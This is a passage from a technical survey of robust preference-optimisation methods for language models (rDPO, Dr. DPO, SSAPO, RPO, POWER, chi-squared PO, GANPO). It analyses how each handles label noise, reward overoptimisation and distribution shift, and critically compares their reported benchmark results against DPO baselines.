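The margin term in rDPO's loss has the opposite sign from DPO-PRO's penalty, so rDPO makes the model more confident. For a pair with a margin of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the gradient weight is 0.50 under rDPO and 0.38 under DPO. It is 0.28 under conservative DPO (cDPO), an older method that averages the losses for the two possible labels. rDPO also gives more weight to false labels, but true ones outnumber them. If noise has turned an 80% preference into 74%, rDPO recovers the 80%, while DPO predicts 74% and cDPO 69%.

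For log-linear policies whose data cover all the features, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as n^(−1/2)/(1 − 2ε). Matching DPO on clean labels therefore takes about 1.6 times as much data when 10% of labels are wrong and 25 times as much when 40% are. The proof also assumes bounded parameters. This matters because the loss on a single label keeps falling as the margin grows, so if a large network can fit each label separately, training could keep increasing the margins on false labels too.

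One test trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews using 10,000 comparisons, with 40% of the preferences reversed. After 1,000 steps, rDPO's reviews scored 0.99 out of 1 for positive sentiment, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. DPO trained on the noisy labels scored 0.88, and cDPO scored 0.83.

The error rate is unknown in real data, so developers have to tune it. On Anthropic's dialogues, the researchers tried four values, measured accuracy on part of the test set and chose 0.1. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO then improved on the SFT model's win rate by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO. rDPO also assumes a uniform error rate, which is doubtful because people presumably make more mistakes on difficult pairs.

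### Dr. DPO lowers the weight of surprising labels

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, avoid estimating an error rate. Their Dr. DPO loss is:

Dr. DPO loss = −β′ · log( average of exp( −ℓ / β′ ) )

Here ℓ is the DPO loss on a record, and β′ controls how unequal the weights are. Differentiating gives each record a weight proportional to exp( −ℓ / β′ ). The sign in the exponent is the opposite of KLDPO's, so records with higher losses get less weight.

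| Loss | DPO | Raising hard pairs (KLDPO, τ = 1) | Lowering hard pairs (Dr. DPO, β′ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

The reversal comes from the start of the derivation, where Wu and colleagues maximise the log-likelihood instead of the loss, which is its negative. Their supposed adversary therefore picks the data that the model already fits best.

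Wu and colleagues give a toy example with two records, one with a loss of 0.1 and one with a flipped label and a loss of 1.0. At β′ = 0.1, nearly all the weight goes to the first record, and the weighted average loss falls from 0.55 to 0.10. They call this a worst-case distribution, but it is close to the best case. Their theoretical guarantee has the same problem because, with consistent signs, it gives a lower bound on the loss on correctly labelled data, whereas a robustness guarantee needs an upper bound.

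Dr. DPO is still a sensible way to handle labelling errors, and Wu and colleagues correctly say that it reduces the influence of wrong pairs on the gradients. They trained Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, on Anthropic's dialogues with randomly flipped labels. The table gives preference accuracy and win rates in per cent. For the win rates, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the dataset's preferred responses.

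| Method | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63 | 61.28 | 55.23 | 54.36 | 49.00 |
| rDPO | 64.37 | 62.53 | 57.11 | 52.15 | 53.54 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22 | 64.19 | 58.83 | 56.67 | 61.65 |

Dr. DPO ranks pairs most accurately at every noise level. Its lead without added flips may come from errors already in the dataset, as the researchers suggest, or from better training in general. The win rates are harder to trust, because Dr. DPO's win rate rose by 5 points when 40% of the labels were wrong, while its accuracy fell by 7. The results from Kim and colleagues are consistent with the direction of Dr. DPO's weights. In their tests, it was the best method at 30% noise but fell below DPO at 60%, where the majority label was wrong and giving that label extra weight did harm.

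### A rare case or a labelling error

Suppose a dataset has 900 coding questions and 100 medical ones, and 10% of the labels in each subject are wrong. Partway through training, the model ranks every coding pair correctly and every medical pair incorrectly. It then disagrees with the 90 wrong coding labels and the 90 correct medical labels. If these 180 records have similar losses, no rule based on loss alone can separate them. Raising their weight strengthens training on the correct medical labels and the wrong coding labels alike, and lowering it weakens training on both.

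The methods also disagree about pairs with many labels. The table shows what a flexible model with unlimited data would predict.

| Method | When 60% of labels favour a response | When 80% do |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60% | 80% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 50% | 67% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |

When 60% of labels favour the first of two responses and 40% favour the second, Dr. DPO pushes the model towards always preferring the first. This is right if everyone prefers the first response and the other labels are mistakes, but not if 40% of users really want the second. In practice, training stops long before the model reaches that certainty. With 40% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO's KL divergence from the reference model was 7.96, slightly below DPO's 8.32.

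Worst-case training of ordinary classifiers has the same difficulty. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found that it performed poorly and erratically on large datasets, and traced this to outliers. Their method combines the two treatments by discarding the worst-fitting examples at each update and then applying worst-case training to the rest, as *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) explains. For the three losses above, DORO might drop the record with a loss of 2.0 and, with an exponential adversary, weight the other two at 0.38 and 0.62.

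DORO's filtering works if labelling errors have higher losses than rare but valid cases. In the example of coding and medical questions they don't, so DORO would discard valid cases along with the errors. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm has no proof of convergence and that its filtering can fail even at estimating a mean.

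More information about the labels would help more than a better formula. Suppose a second annotator, who is also wrong 10% of the time but independently, relabels the 180 contested pairs. This annotator should confirm about 81 of the medical labels and only 9 of the coding ones, so 90% of the confirmed labels would be right. Recording the topic and annotator for each pair would also help, because surprising labels that cluster in one topic or one group of users suggest a real difference, while scattered ones look more like mistakes. Developers could also hold back some of the medical pairs. If training on the others improves predictions for these, the labels contain a real pattern.

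To find pairs that may need another label, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, train a policy to search for comparisons on which several preference models disagree. On held-out data, the search found more comparisons that both exceeded a disagreement threshold and reversed the preference of a trusted reference judge. Disagreement won't reveal errors that all the models share, and shared errors are likely when the models learned from the same faulty labels.

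### A leader, a follower and self-written labels

*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies worst-case training to labels that the model produces itself. Its framework, Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization (SGPO), treats training as a game in which the policy, as leader, moves first and anticipates the follower's response. The follower changes the distribution of the policy's margins, within a Wasserstein distance ρ, to maximise the average loss.

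Chu and colleagues claim that SGPO has a large theoretical advantage over DPO in regret, the shortfall from the best policy for the shifted distribution. They say SGPO's regret is at most 2ρ for shifts within the radius, while DPO's grows in proportion to the shift. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) lists this guarantee among SGPO's features.

The claimed advantage conflicts with the paper's own results. One of its lemmas states that, when margins can take any value, the follower's worst case is:

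worst-case loss = DPO loss + ρ

The logistic loss rises by at most one for each unit of margin lost, and the follower can get arbitrarily close to that limit by moving a tiny share of the pairs very far. This adds the same ρ to every policy's worst-case loss, so SGPO and DPO have the same best policy. The definition of regret is also faulty, because it scores each policy on a fixed distribution of margins that doesn't depend on the policy. Every policy therefore gets the same score and has zero regret.

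The practical algorithm, SSAPO, avoids the equivalence by keeping margins within a range and approximating the loss with straight lines. Chu and colleagues say that its reweighting reduces the influence of noisy labels, but in the published optimisation problem each pair's weights sum to one, so no pair loses weight overall. A follower that maximises the loss would also have no incentive to reduce a false label's influence.

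Training starts with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback. In each of three further rounds, the current model writes several answers to each new prompt, ranks them and trains on the resulting pairs. These rounds use 58,000 prompts in all. The method needs no further human labels, but it isn't strictly offline because it generates new responses during training.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate was 24.44% with SSAPO and 9.03% with DPO, and Llama-3-8B's was 33.33% with SSAPO and 20.61% with DPO. However, the DPO models were trained on only the 2,000 starting pairs, so a fairer baseline is SSAPO with a radius of zero, which is DPO with self-annotation and no adversary. On Mistral, this baseline reached 19.76%, compared with 23.20% at a radius of 0.05. Self-annotation therefore accounts for about three quarters of the gain from 9.03% to 23.20%.

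The remaining 3.4 points are also uncertain. Increasing the number of straight lines in the approximation from six to seven should make it more accurate, but it lowered the win rate by 4.2 points. In another test, Chu and colleagues reversed a quarter of the starting labels. Mistral's win rate fell from 26.90% to 19.70%, but Llama's rose from 33.33% to 43.74%. They suggest that the noise kept Llama from overfitting. Without repeated runs, Llama's 10-point gain is better evidence of how much the results vary than of robustness to wrong labels.

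## Training against the worst plausible reward model

A fixed dataset contains no information about responses that nobody compared, and DPO does not determine their reward. Pessimistic methods train the policy against an adversary, which picks a reward model that still fits the comparisons but gives the policy's own responses low scores. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) showed that one version of this min-max problem reduces to the DPO loss plus an imitation loss, a combination it calls RPO. RPO beat DPO in most of the paper's tests, usually by a small margin, but a similar loss did worse than DPO in most of another group's comparisons. The theory behind RPO covers new prompts only if similar prompts were common enough in training.

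### One comparison and three responses

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that has no prompt and three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives a and b a probability of 0.45 each and c a probability of 0.10. The dataset contains one comparison, in which a beats b. The DPO loss is then:

DPO loss = log( 1 + ( π(b) / π(a) )^β )

As in the toy case from the first section, the loss is at its minimum whenever b has zero probability, regardless of how the rest is divided between a and c. A policy that splits its probability equally between a and c therefore minimises the loss, although c is the worst response. Its average true reward is 0.5, lower than the reference policy's 0.675.

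An explicit reward model has the same gap. The comparison shows that a should score higher than b but doesn't constrain the score of c. If the reward model happens to score c above a, RLHF will move probability to c as well. The learned reward then rises while the true reward falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

The example generalises. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) considered datasets in which no response appears in more than one pair, and a model that can set each response's probability separately. They proved that the DPO loss is then at its minimum whenever every rejected response has zero probability and every preferred response has a nonzero probability, even if nearly all the probability goes to responses outside the dataset. A larger β slows the approach to such a solution but doesn't rule it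 out.

If each of the three responses had its own adjustable score, DPO's gradient would raise the score of a, lower that of b and leave that of c unchanged. Training from the reference policy would then shrink the probability of c towards zero and end at the right answer.

Fisch and colleagues show how DPO can fail when a model uses the same parameters for different responses, as language models do. They analyse a very simple model that chooses each word independently, with one score per word. Suppose the preferred response is "good clear summary", the rejected one is "bad clear summary", and the model knows only these four words. DPO raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad". When the scores reach 3 and −3, the preferred response is about 400 times as likely as the rejected one. But its probability has fallen from 1.6% to 0.2%, while that of "good good good" has risen from 1.6%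 to 75%. Real language models take context into account, so they are less likely to fail this crudely.

### From a worst-case reward to an imitation loss

Write L(r) for the logistic loss of a reward model r on the comparisons. RPO starts from this game:

maximise over π, minimise over r: η · average of [ r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ] + L(r)

Here y comes from the policy and y₀ from a fixed baseline policy, which is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The adversary chooses r to lower the policy's reward relative to the baseline, but L(r) rises if r contradicts the data. The constant η sets the trade-off between these two effects, so there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible reward models.

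The derivation has four steps.

1. Exchange the order, so that the adversary moves first and the policy responds to a known reward.
2. Solve the policy's problem. This is the RLHF problem from the DPO derivation, with the solution π_r = π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z and the value β · log Z(x). The adversary is left to minimise η · average of [ β · log Z(x) − r(x, y₀) ] + L(r).
3. Express the reward through the policy, as r = β · log( π_r / π_ref ) + β · log Z. The two terms with Z cancel, and the bracket becomes −β · log( π_r(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x) ). The reference policy is fixed, so its part is a constant.
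4. Make the same substitution in L(r), which turns it into the DPO loss.

The result is a single minimisation over the policy:

RPO loss = DPO loss + η · β · average of −log π(y₀|x)

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues use the dataset's preferred responses as the baseline, so the second term is the ordinary SFT loss on those responses. In the three-response example, this term rewards putting probability on *a*, and the only minimiser puts all the probability there. DPO already computes the log-probability of the preferred response, so the extra term adds almost no computation.

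### Why a larger β is not a substitute

For one pair with margin m, DPO's update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, both with weight β · σ(−m). Changing β changes the size of the update but not its direction. RPO increases the preferred response's weight to β · ( σ(−m) + η ) and leaves the rejected response's weight unchanged, which changes the update's direction as well as its size.

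The first section described two models with the same DPO loss on a pair, where the second model's log-probability for the preferred response was 5 lower. The second model's RPO loss is higher by 5 · η · β, so RPO favours the model that gives the preferred response a higher probability.

The relative strength of the two terms depends on η. At η = 0.005, the imitation term starts at 1% of the preference term's strength and overtakes it only when the margin exceeds 5.3. The comparison with SRPO used a far smaller η for RPO.

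### When the order can be exchanged

Liu and colleagues place two conditions on the set of reward models so that the minimum and the maximum can be exchanged. The set must be compact, which roughly means closed and bounded. For any weighted average of two reward models, it must also contain a model that serves the adversary at least as well against every policy. A set that includes every weighted average of its members, such as the set of linear reward models, meets the second condition. The exchange also relies on the KL penalty, which makes the best policy for each reward unique. Without the penalty, the exchange could preserve the value of the game but return the wrong policy.

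Neural networks generally don't satisfy the averaging condition, since the average of two networks' outputs is usually not the output of a single network of the same size. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, call the condition unrealistic for language models and construct a case where it fails and DPO with an imitation loss loses its theoretical guarantee. The derivation is therefore a good reason to try the imitation loss, but it doesn't prove that the loss solves the worst-case problem for a real language model.

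### What the data have to cover

Under these conditions, Liu and colleagues compare RPO's policy with any other policy π of the reader's choice. With N comparisons and rewards between 0 and R, they prove that, with high probability:

reward of π − reward of RPO's policy ≤ [ K · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) + KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ] / √N

K grows with the variety of reward models under consideration. C, the coverage coefficient, measures how wrong a reward model can be about π's responses when it is nearly right about the responses in the dataset. C is small if π mostly gives responses like those in the data, but it can be infinite if π gives responses that nobody compared, in which case the bound guarantees nothing.

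The main benefit of pessimism is that the data need to cover only π well, a condition called single-policy coverage. Without pessimism, training can push the policy toward a single badly overrated response anywhere, so the data have to cover every policy that training might reach. Huang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that DPO has this weakness.

In the three-response example, RPO is guaranteed to do about as well as a policy that always answers a, but not as well as a policy that answers c. RPO would avoid c even if it were the best response, because a pessimistic method treats responses of unknown quality as bad.

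The bound is useful for showing which quantities affect the guarantee, but it is too loose to predict a real model's performance. With R = 5 and 60,000 comparisons, the right-hand side is at least 55, although the difference in reward can't exceed 5.

### What the theory promises for new prompts

Liu and colleagues account for new prompts by measuring the policy's reward on a distribution of prompts d₀ that may differ from the prompts in the dataset. They assume that d₀ is known, and the imitation loss averages over it. A developer would therefore need a sample of the prompts that users will send, with suitable baseline responses. In the experiments, however, the imitation loss uses the training prompts.

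The bound also extends to another prompt distribution d₁, which need not be known in advance, provided the ratio d₁(x)/d₀(x) has a finite maximum over all prompts x. The loss of reward under d₁ is then at most that maximum times the bound under d₀.

In the earlier example, the share of medical questions rose from 20% to 50%, so the largest ratio is 2.5 and the bound becomes 2.5 times as large. If legal questions appear that were absent from d₀, the ratio is infinite and the result gives no finite bound. Moving from Reddit posts to news articles has practically the same effect. A KL adversary has the same limitation.

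The result also applies beyond RPO to any training method, including DPO, that has a bound on its average shortfall under d₀. The result compares the trained policy with one that gives the best response to every prompt, so the shortfall is never negative, and changing the mix of prompts can multiply its average by at most the largest ratio. This comparison also requires the dataset to cover the best responses.

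To check whether the condition holds for two benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, Liu and colleagues converted the prompts into 1,536-dimensional embeddings. They plotted the two dimensions along which the training prompts vary most and judged that the training prompts approximately cover the benchmark prompts. This is weak evidence, because prompts that overlap in two dimensions may be far apart in the other 1,534, and a scatter plot doesn't show the largest ratio between two densities.

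### RPO and DPO on two chat models

The main experiments follow the recipe for Zephyr, a series of open chat models trained with DPO. One model started from Mistral-7B and was trained on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts. The other started from Gemma-7B and was trained on a mixture of about 7,000 comparisons. DPO and RPO used the same learning rate, batch size and β. For the first row of the table, GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 150 held-out prompts for each model.

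| Test | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison, held-out prompts | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 21.15% | 23.28% | 15.36% | 15.51% |
| AlpacaEval, unadjusted | 17.27% | 21.01% | 13.69% | 13.85% |

RPO is ahead in every row. With 150 prompts, however, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, so neither direct comparison establishes a difference. On AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts, the Gemma models are effectively tied. The Mistral model gains 3.7 points, or 2.1 after adjustment for length, so longer answers may account for part of the gain. Each result comes from a single training run.

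During training, DPO steadily lowered the log-probability of the preferred responses. RPO's imitation loss kept it notably higher, as the theory predicts. Liu and colleagues treat this as evidence of less overoptimisation. It is suggestive at best, since a policy can also improve by moving from the dataset's preferred responses to better ones.

Anyone repeating the test would need to check the weight on the imitation loss. Liu and colleagues give η as 0.005 but don't make clear whether the code also multiplies it by β, as the formula does. On the Mistral model, where β was 0.01, leaving out β would make the imitation term as strong as the preference term at the start of training, instead of 1% as strong.

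MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which Liu and colleagues present as tests of generalisation, test a mild prompt shift. Their prompts differ from the training prompts, but both benchmarks consist of general questions for a chat assistant, much like UltraFeedback. By the researchers' own argument, the training prompts cover such questions.

### Three relatives of RPO

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) proposes POWER, which keeps RPO's worst-case reward but replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. The bonus is a weighted entropy, −Σ w(y) · π(y) · log π(y), where w(y) is one over the response's length. Unlike RPO's bound, POWER's does not get worse when the best policy that the data cover is far from the reference policy. POWER's loss divides each log-probability by the response's length, uses no reference policy and includes a length-adjusted imitation term. It guards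 against a poor response that is rarely compared and wins by luck, but not against a good one that loses by luck. A second version, POWER-DL, therefore adjusts the labels during training so that rarely compared pairs have little effect and the model's preferences on those pairs stay close to their initial values. The supporting theory relies on how often each pair appears, but in most preference datasets nearly every pair appears only once.

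Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), proposed by Huang and colleagues, modifies DPO without adding an explicit adversary. It replaces log z with z + log z, where z = π/π_ref, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. It also limits extreme margins. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL penalty alone lets the best policy make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The added penalty lowers that limit to roughly 11 times. In one of their examples, the reference policy gives a decent response a probability of 50% and two untested responses 5% each. One untested response is excellent and the other is worthless, but the learned reward mixes them up. At β = 0.1, DPO would put 94% on the worthless response and χPO 26%. χPO has a single-policy guarantee without the averaging condition, but the theory assumes that the compared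 responses came from the reference policy. Rashidinejad and Tian object that in the example DPO changes its estimates of responses absent from the training data, which gradient descent with a separate parameter for each response would not do.

Fisch and colleagues return to explicit reward models. They use a squared loss to train the policy so that differences in its implicit reward match differences in a reward model's scores. Because those scores are finite, the loss does not push the implicit rewards to grow without limit. For the pessimistic version, they take a set of reward models and maximise the policy's worst-case improvement over the reference policy. This adds a penalty, KL( π_ref ‖ π ), which is RPO's imitation loss with the reference policy's own responses as the baseline. The equivalence again depends on the set containing averages of its members. Suppose one reward model favours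 the first of two responses, another favours the second by the same amount, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. The safest choice is to keep the reference policy, but with only these two models in the set, the theorem would give a policy that fits one of them. A small set may also contain no good approximation to the true reward, while a very large one keeps the policy at its starting point.

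Rashidinejad and Tian compared several of these methods on Llama-3-8B in four setups. Two used existing datasets with responses from other sources. In the other two, the starting model generated the responses and a reward model selected the best and worst. Each cell gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, then the win rate on Arena-Hard, both in per cent.

| Method | HelpSteer2, existing responses | HelpSteer2, own responses | UltraFeedback, existing responses | UltraFeedback, own responses |
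|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.5 / 10.0 | 40.9 / 29.6 | 22.5 / 13.3 | 44.2 / 38.4 |
| DPO with imitation loss | 18.3 / 7.9 | 39.9 / 27.0 | 19.1 / 9.5 | 46.0 / 39.0 |
| χPO | 11.1 / 5.1 | 42.1 / 35.8 | 13.2 / 8.9 | 44.3 / 34.7 |
| SimPO | 25.4 / 13.7 | 43.2 / 32.6 | 24.4 / 16.4 | 43.2 / 26.8 |
| POWER | 29.6 / 19.0 | 43.5 / 31.5 | 23.7 / 16.0 | 46.9 / 38.0 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 / 21.5 | 47.2 / 34.8 | 27.0 / 17.3 | 49.0 / 41.5 |

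Adding an imitation loss to DPO lowered both scores in three of the four setups. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' results, though the effect of the loss depends on its weight. χPO scored far below DPO when trained on existing responses, but about the same or better on AlpacaEval when trained on the model's own responses. This fits χPO's theory, which requires responses from the reference policy, but the two kinds of setup also used different starting models.

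POWER-DL beat DPO throughout, by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval, but the worst-case reward may not be the main reason. SimPO does not use a worst-case reward, though like POWER it adjusts for length and drops the reference policy. In the setup with the largest gains, SimPO beat DPO by 6.8 points and POWER beat it by 11.1.

Fisch and colleagues tested a shift in the preference data, with training and test posts drawn from the same collection. They trained Google's PaLM 2-XS to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model instead of human judges to label the training pairs and score the trained models' summaries. Each training set contained 30,000 pairs, selected so that the longer summary was preferred in 20% to 80% of them, depending on the set. Distillation, especially the pessimistic version, did about as well as DPO and IPO when the data had no length bias and significantly better when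 it did. In one version, the researchers trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases. Developers can use this approach only for a bias they already know about.

### An adversary that reads the model's internal representations

*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses an adversary for another purpose. They argue that differences in token probabilities are a poor measure of how far a model has moved. "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" have similar meanings but share few tokens, while "Hi there" and "Hit there" look similar but mean different things. Their method, GANPO, compares the vectors in the model's final layer instead.

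These vectors have no known probability density, so the researchers can't calculate a KL divergence between them. Instead, they use a technique from generative adversarial networks, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell two sources of data apart. At each training step, the policy and the frozen reference model process the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt. One discriminator learns to distinguish the two models' vectors for preferred responses, and another does the same for rejected ones. An update to the policy then lowers the DPO loss and makes its vectors harder to tell from the reference model's.

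With ideal discriminators, this amounts to a penalty on the distance between the two sets of vectors. The adversary measures how far the policy has moved rather than selecting a worse reward or dataset. Training still has to alternate between the networks, because the adversary cannot be eliminated algebraically as it can in RPO. GANPO also compares vectors only for responses in the dataset, so in the three-response example it would place no direct limit on c.

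Jiang and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval, GANPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from DPO's 27.8% to 29.7% for Gemma and from 32.3% to 33.9% for Llama, while answer lengths hardly changed. These gains are close to the sampling error, and they depended on the type of discriminator. The 29.7% result for Gemma used a small transformer, and a simpler network reached only 27.5%, slightly below DPO. Training the Gemma model took about 4% longer with GANPO than with DPO.

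The researchers used higher sampling temperatures, which make token choice more random, as a stand-in for distribution shift. GANPO's lead over DPO grew at temperatures of 1 and above. On IFEval, DPO's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points between temperatures of 0 and 1, and GANPO's fell less. The prompts stayed the same, so this is an unusual kind of response shift, caused by noise in the model's own output. The result shows that GANPO is more robust when a response starts to go wrong, but the test didn't cover unfamiliar subjects.

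On text sampled at temperatures of 1.5 and 2, the discriminator's scores had correlations of 0.59 and 0.52 with those of a strong reward model, compared with 0.14 and −0.50 for a reward model trained on UltraFeedback. Text sampled at these temperatures is often garbled, so the discriminator may mainly be detecting broken language.

### Tasks unlike the training data

The largest prompt shifts in these studies came from school mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, a Gemma model trained with RPO scored 49.9%, compared with 45.3% for DPO and 45.4% before preference training. RPO also gained 3.4 points on easy science questions but was level with DPO on hard ones and on a basic programming test. For these runs, Liu and colleagues averaged the imitation loss over tokens and gave it a weight of 0.2, so the results are for a different version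 of RPO from the one in their chat tests.

In the HelpSteer2 setup with existing responses, DPO lowered the starting model's GSM8K score by 4.6 points and POWER-DL lowered it by 0.6. With existing responses from UltraFeedback, DPO raised the score by 5.5 points and POWER-DL raised it by 7.1. GANPO scored within half a point of DPO on mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and factual accuracy. Like the exam benchmarks in earlier sections, these tests don't measure whether people would prefer the model's answers in a new domain.

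To test directly whether pessimism about the reward also helps when the prompts change, one could train models on preferences from one domain and have a judge compare their answers in another. Fisch and colleagues trained DPO and pessimistic models on the same Reddit comparisons, but evaluated them only on more Reddit posts. A judge could then compare the same models' summaries of news articles.

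## What the comparisons with DPO measure

Most papers on min-max training report that their method beats DPO, but these results are weak evidence that the method protects against a particular shift. Nearly every test uses a shift at least partly outside the range the objective covers. DPO baselines can also differ between papers by as much as a robust method differs from DPO, and some rankings reverse when the model or measure changes.

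The table takes one test of each method, choosing a clear shift where there was one. Leads are in percentage points.

| Method | Model size | What the adversary controls | Shift tested | Measure | Lead over DPO | Does the objective cover the shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRPO | 7B | Revisions of each answer | Reddit posts to news articles | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | 10.5 before revision | No |
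| KLDPO | 8B | Weights of existing records | General prompts to exam tasks | IFEval | 13 | No |
| WDPO | 3B | Small changes to embeddings | General prompts to exam tasks | IFEval | 7 | No |
| Total variation DPO, radius 0.8 | 2B | Weights of existing records | Two other preference datasets | Preference accuracy | 1.4 and 2.4 | Not for new prompts |
| Group-robust DPO with limited weights | 0.5B | Group proportions | Unequal groups to equal ones | Worst-group accuracy | 0.6 | Partly |
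| TPO | 0.5B | Groups, prompt embeddings and labels | All three changed at once | Average preference accuracy | 2.7 | Partly |
| DPO-PRO | 3.8B | Preference share on each pair | 30% label noise | Win rate, GPT-4o-mini as judge | −1.0 to −2.9 | Partly |
| RPO | 7B | The reward model | Chat prompts from another benchmark | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 2.1 | Probably |

SRPO and KLDPO show the two largest leads over DPO, both under shifts that their objectives don't cover. These gains would still be useful to a developer, but the worst-case guarantee can't explain them. They might come from milder training or a weak baseline instead.

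"Partly" in the table means that the adversary could make the right kind of change, but not a large enough one. In DPO-PRO, even with the largest radius tested, 0.1, the adversary can move the noisy 70% share of a unanimous pair only to between about 56% and 84%, so it cannot reach the true share of 100%. TPO's label adversary could flip at most a fifth of the label on any pair, whereas a change of taste from fear to anger can reverse the label completely.

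The five-country survey experiment by Ramesh and colleagues is the test that most closely matches its method's objective, but it compared the method with IPO rather than DPO.

A test can also involve less shift than its description suggests. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, the source of the total variation method, treats HHH Alignment and MT-Bench as out-of-distribution. But its training data, Unified-Feedback, include Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, and HHH Alignment also comes from Anthropic. When the researchers removed those comparisons, an ordinary reward model's accuracy on HHH Alignment fell from 83.3% to 78.2%. The DPO runs apparently kept those comparisons in the training data.

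### Two DPO baselines on the same benchmarks

Xu et al. and Jian and Yang each trained Llama models of three sizes and tested them on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The table gives their percentage scores on instruction following (IFEval) and competition mathematics (MATH). For KLDPO and TPO, it shows the best score on each benchmark among the reported settings.

| Benchmark and model | DPO (Xu) | KLDPO (Xu) | DPO (Jian and Yang) | TPO (Jian and Yang) |
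|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, 1B | 48 | 56 | 51.3 | 53.1 |
| IFEval, 3B | 55 | 74 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| IFEval, 8B | 62 | 75 | 75.4 | 79.6 |
| MATH, 1B | 8 | 8 | 8.1 | 9.4 |
| MATH, 3B | 8 | 19 | 21.4 | 21.1 |
| MATH, 8B | 3 | 24 | 19.5 | 20.9 |

With the 8B model, the two DPO baselines differ by about 13 points on IFEval and 16 on MATH. KLDPO leads its own baseline by 13 points on IFEval and 21 on MATH. Against the other group's DPO model, it would have no lead on IFEval and a lead of less than 5 points on MATH.

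The 3B results are more favourable to KLDPO. It scores about 2 points below the stronger DPO baseline on MATH but 12.5 points above it on IFEval, so a weak baseline doesn't explain every gain.

Both groups trained on the best and worst of several sampled responses, as scored by ArmoRM. Xu and colleagues took their prompts from HelpSteer2, set β to 0.01 and the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁷, and used the model after two passes over the data. Jian and Yang took their prompts from UltraFeedback, set β to 0.1 and the learning rate ten times as high, and made one pass. Because so many settings differ, it isn't possible to tell from this comparison which one weakened the first baseline.

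There is good evidence that training damaged the 8B DPO model. Between the second and fourth passes, its IFEval score fell from 62% to 53%, as did its scores on most of the mathematics subtests. After two passes it solved 5% of the problems in pre-algebra, the most basic mathematics subtest, while the 1B DPO model solved 19%. KLDPO's 8B models solved 41% to 42%. The training data consisted of general prompts with preference labels, so KLDPO more likely preserved the model's existing mathematical ability than added to it.

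The choice of when to stop training may have made the damage worse. Xu and colleagues stopped at two passes because that gave the best result among the points they reported for the 1B model, and they trained the larger models for a similar time. For the 8B model they report DPO only after two and four passes, so an earlier checkpoint might have scored higher.

Neither paper reports how the Llama models scored before preference training, although running the benchmarks on those models would require no training at all.

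DPO may also have been a weak baseline in Jian and Yang's emotion tests. Without any shift, DPO's accuracy was 88.75% with the 1B Llama model and 85.24% with the 3B one, while TPO scored about 90.6% with both. Jian and Yang observe that, within each model family, TPO gained more where DPO was weaker, and suggest that DPO left more room for improvement there. The fixed β and learning rate may also have suited the smaller model better. The comparison between sizes is imperfect, because the pairs used for each model may have been made from its own completions.

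### Rankings that change with the model and the measure

Jian and Yang also tested WDPO and Dr. DPO, which gives surprising labels less weight. The table shows each method's lead over DPO in points. The emotion columns compare average preference accuracy when groups, prompts and preferences all change, and the last column compares averages over the six leaderboard benchmarks.

| Method | Emotion test, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Emotion test, Llama-3.2-1B | Leaderboard, Llama-3.2-1B |
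|---|---|---|---|
| WDPO | 1.61 | −0.73 | −0.30 |
| Dr. DPO | −1.33 | −1.93 | 0.65 |
| TPO | 2.65 | 0.87 | 0.47 |

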